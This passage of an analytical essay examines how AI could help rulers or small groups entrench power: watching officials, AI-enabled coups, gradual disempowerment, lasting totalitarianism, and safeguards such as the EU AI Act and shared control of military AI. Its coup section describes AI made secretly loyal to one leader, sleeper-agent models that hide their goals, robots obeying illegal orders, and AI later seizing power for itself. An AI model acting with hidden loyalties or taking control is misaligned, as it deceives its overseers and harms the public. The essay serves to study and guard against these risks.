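Even the last figure is a long way from permanent rule. But these numbers understate what the public would lose, because a coup leader who faces a mobilized population has a reason to promise democratic reforms. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup* points out, a leader who faces no mass protest has fewer constraints on repression and less need for broad support.

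### How AI could protect a ruler from insiders

Some dictators escape their allies' control without AI. Svolik explains that a dictator's allies can limit his power only by threatening to overthrow him. They can't be sure a coup would succeed, so they may tolerate a small grab for power, which leaves the dictator stronger and the next coup riskier. A dictator who makes several such grabs without being overthrown becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom allies can no longer credibly threaten. Svolik thinks this is rare because the allies usually act in time.

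AI could make it less rare. Finding a few organizers among millions of people is difficult, but that difficulty mostly disappears when the ruler only has to watch a few hundred officials. Suppose 10 of 300 senior officials are plotting, and a system catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10 plotters and 3 loyal officials. With the same error rates, the search of 10 million people produced a list that was 99% harmless people.

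Real plotters would know about the AI system watching them and might run it themselves. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. A ruler who relied on AI to watch his officials would have to worry about whoever controlled the AI.

Established autocrats also age and die, as Stalin did of a stroke, and Geddes and colleagues find that one-man regimes rarely survive a change of leader. Dictatorships do seem to be lasting longer. Democracy Digest reports that the typical one ruled for about 10 years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since, and that the researchers who calculated this partly attribute the increase to digital tools. But Frantz and colleagues could not detect that more digital repression made a dictatorship last longer, so the reason for the trend remains uncertain.

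### AI-enabled coups

In the scenarios about AI, a ruler might not need insiders at all. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. They describe three things that would make this possible.

One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. In one example, a government facing a foreign rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which should come first when the two conflict. The robots might then follow an illegal order that soldiers would have refused.

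AI could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company whose staff were mostly AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army could eventually buy some of them. Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents," models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

Third, a few people could get exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to design weapons, hack into military robots or plan a takeover. They might not need to control much of the military, since a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup by keeping other forces from intervening.

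All of this requires AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought does not assume that a single company leads the field, or that the country is already autocratic. The scenario could happen whether or not developers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. If they can't, the coup might succeed at first and the AI might later take power for itself. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that this danger might discourage people from attempting such a coup.

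This scenario would solve the ruler's problem with insiders, because once in power he could replace even his loyal supporters. But first, generals and officials would have to approve, buy and install the machines that made them dispensable, and they have good reasons to object. Svolik's theory suggests they might still fail to stop him, because each purchase would look like a small step and nobody would want to be the first to rebel.

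### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in which nobody has to seize power. They distinguish between the influence people use deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and the influence people have because society can't function without them. They think AI would weaken the second kind, and they expect the first kind to weaken with it.

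Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output. Most people get that money by working, so if AI did the work, companies would have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with human artists and companions. A state that taxed AI profits would depend less on its citizens.

Changes in one area would speed up changes in the others. A company that replaced its workers with AI could spend some of the savings on lobbying against laws that protect workers. Young people might not train for jobs they expect AI to take, which would give employers another reason to use AI.

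In the milder outcome, people stay rich but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the worse one, people eventually can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The scenario assumes that AI becomes better or cheaper than people in almost every role, and that anyone who keeps using people loses out to competitors. It also assumes that governments don't stop the process, which seems the most doubtful part. Many voters would lose their jobs well before they lost the right to vote, and they could demand taxes or limits on automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that countries which resisted would fall behind.

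This kind of entrenchment would be hard to notice. Geddes and colleagues date the start of an autocracy from an event, such as a coup or the arrest of opposition politicians. If elections stayed competitive but winning them gave people little control over anything important, they would still classify the country as a democracy.

### Concentrated power and lasting totalitarianism

An 80,000 Hours profile combines the two routes, describing how power grabs, enormous wealth and interference with people's ability to understand events could strengthen each other. In its invented example, a company called Apex AI uses an early lead to gain three of the nine seats on a council that controls American AI development. By 2035, AI from Apex and another company drafts the council's proposals, evaluates them and filters the public's news. The council already does what executives want, so they don't need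 to seize control of it, although they could.

The profile also gives reasons why this might not happen. AI might not speed up its own development enough to give one company a lasting lead. Regulators could intervene. Most powerful people today would lose out if a small group took over, so they have a strong reason to prevent it.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* examines the risk of a totalitarian government lasting for many centuries. Foreign enemies, internal resistance and failed successions have ended such governments before, and AI could help a ruler guard against all three. To avoid a failed succession, a dying dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and police, with instructions to keep pursuing his goals. Error-correcting software could stop those goals from changing.

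80,000 Hours multiplies three rough guesses to estimate the risk over the next century:

25% (technology makes entrenchment possible) × 25% (someone tries it) × 5% (they succeed) ≈ 0.3%.

The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in the profile, puts a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. Caplan therefore seems to consider foreign states by far the most important safeguard.

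These numbers are of little use for judging whether AI could help one government ignore its people for several decades. That would be much easier than dominating the world for a thousand years, so it should be more likely. The 5% in the calculation is also low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so it should be higher for anyone who already assumes that resistance no longer works.

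Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover capabilities. The profile on power concentration cites one in which researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance that it could do every human occupation only by 2116. A job consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The survey was done in 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

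A scenario shows how one event could lead to another, but not how likely the whole sequence is. Extra detail makes a scenario more vivid but also gives it more ways to be wrong. If a scenario has six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only about a 12% chance. But there may be many routes to the same outcome, so even if each scenario is unlikely, that is not strong evidence that power will stay dispersed.

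### Hardening autocracies and sliding democracies

An autocrat faces fewer obstacles to entrenching himself with AI than an elected leader does. He already commands the police and controls most of the courts and media, and needs AI only to deal with the threats that remain. An elected leader has to weaken several independent institutions first, while people can still vote, sue and strike. Full collapses of democracy into dictatorship are rare, and 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

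| Remaining check | In an autocracy | In a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Seldom decide who governs | Can remove a leader before control is complete |
| Courts | Usually depend on the ruler | Can delay a leader and force disclosure, but rely on others to enforce their rulings |
| Federalism | Regional officials often owe their posts to the center | Regions with their own police and budgets can refuse to cooperate |
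| Rival AI companies | Operate only with the ruler's permission | Can refuse contracts or supply the leader's opponents |
| Foreign states | Can withhold chips or use force, but may also sell surveillance systems | Can do the same, though allies may hesitate to act against a friend |

Elections can remove a leader even after he has spent years weakening the institutions that constrain him, as Hungary's voters showed in April 2026 when they removed Viktor Orbán after 16 years. But elections happen only every few years, and AI might develop too quickly for voters to respond in time. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows the limits of courts and companies as checks on government, since the courts disagreed and the government had other suppliers.

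Federalism may protect people better because a region has its own officials and money. American states, for example, run elections and most policing. This protection would be much weaker if the national government had an automated force that could take over a state's streets without help from local police. If a ruler had defeated every other check, foreign states would be the main one left, but they brought down only 16 of the 303 rulers in Svolik's count. They also have little reason to act against a government that represses its own people but leaves its neighbors alone.

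### Safeguards against each part of the argument

Limits on biometric surveillance would make it harder for a state to find organizers. The European Union's AI Act bans police from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other physical traits, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in some serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve these uses in advance.

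These exceptions could cover a protest movement if a government called it terrorist, as Spanish investigators did with Tsunami Democràtic. The Act also exempts national security, and Barez, Friend and colleagues warn in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that this leaves the law open to interpretation. Police can search recorded footage afterward under looser conditions, even though Delhi's cameras seemed most useful to police for that kind of search. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to develop technical protections, such as phone software that scrambles faces, but they acknowledge that updated recognition systems could defeat such tools.

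Shared control of military AI is meant to prevent a ruler from replacing soldiers with machines that obey only him. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Whether this helps depends on what the other forces do if one joins a coup. Suppose there are five automated forces, each with an independent 10% chance of obeying an illegal order to seize power. If a ruler needs three of them, he has about a 1% chance of success, compared with 10% if there were only one force. But if one force is enough because the others stand aside, his chance rises to 41%.

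Dividing the military therefore works only if the other forces are willing to fight, and then it can lead to war. Sudan's dictator Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to balance the army. The two forces removed him together in 2019 and went to war with each other in 2023. Requiring several officials to approve the use of a single force would avoid this danger but could slow a country's defense. A powerful leader could also abolish such rules. Forethought accepts this but argues that he could not remove some of them alone, and that he might never consider a coup if the rules kept the opportunity from arising.

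Wide access to AI would help people resist by giving opposition parties, journalists and unions some of the same abilities as the government. The main objection is that terrorists could use the same systems to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests releasing capabilities widely only when this is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted bodies, such as legislatures and auditors. Even full access would not make people equal to a state that had far more computing power. Safeguards against one group can also help another seize power. For example, stronger government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

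Spreading ownership of AI's returns would give people an income when employers no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues object that people could become rich this way and still lose their influence. A shareholder can't go on strike, and a government that no longer feared the public could take the shares away. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. In 2018 voters elected a candidate who had promised larger payments. They could do this because their votes still counted, so ownership seems to depend on democracy more than it protects it.

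One objection to keeping revolt possible at all is that a state too weak to suppress a revolt may also be too weak to stop a civil war. Geddes and colleagues report that long civil wars followed the overthrow of monarchs in Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. But totalitarian governments are dangerous too. 80,000 Hours attributes tens of millions of deaths, and perhaps more than 100 million, to the worst crimes of such governments in the twentieth century.

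In rich democracies this trade-off is fairly small, because guerrilla war is already nearly impossible there, while people can still march, strike and refuse orders. Governments there could protect those abilities without giving up control of the countryside. The choice is harder in a poor country whose government can't protect its villages from armed groups. AI surveillance might save many lives there by ending an insurgency, but leave people with a government they could no longer remove.
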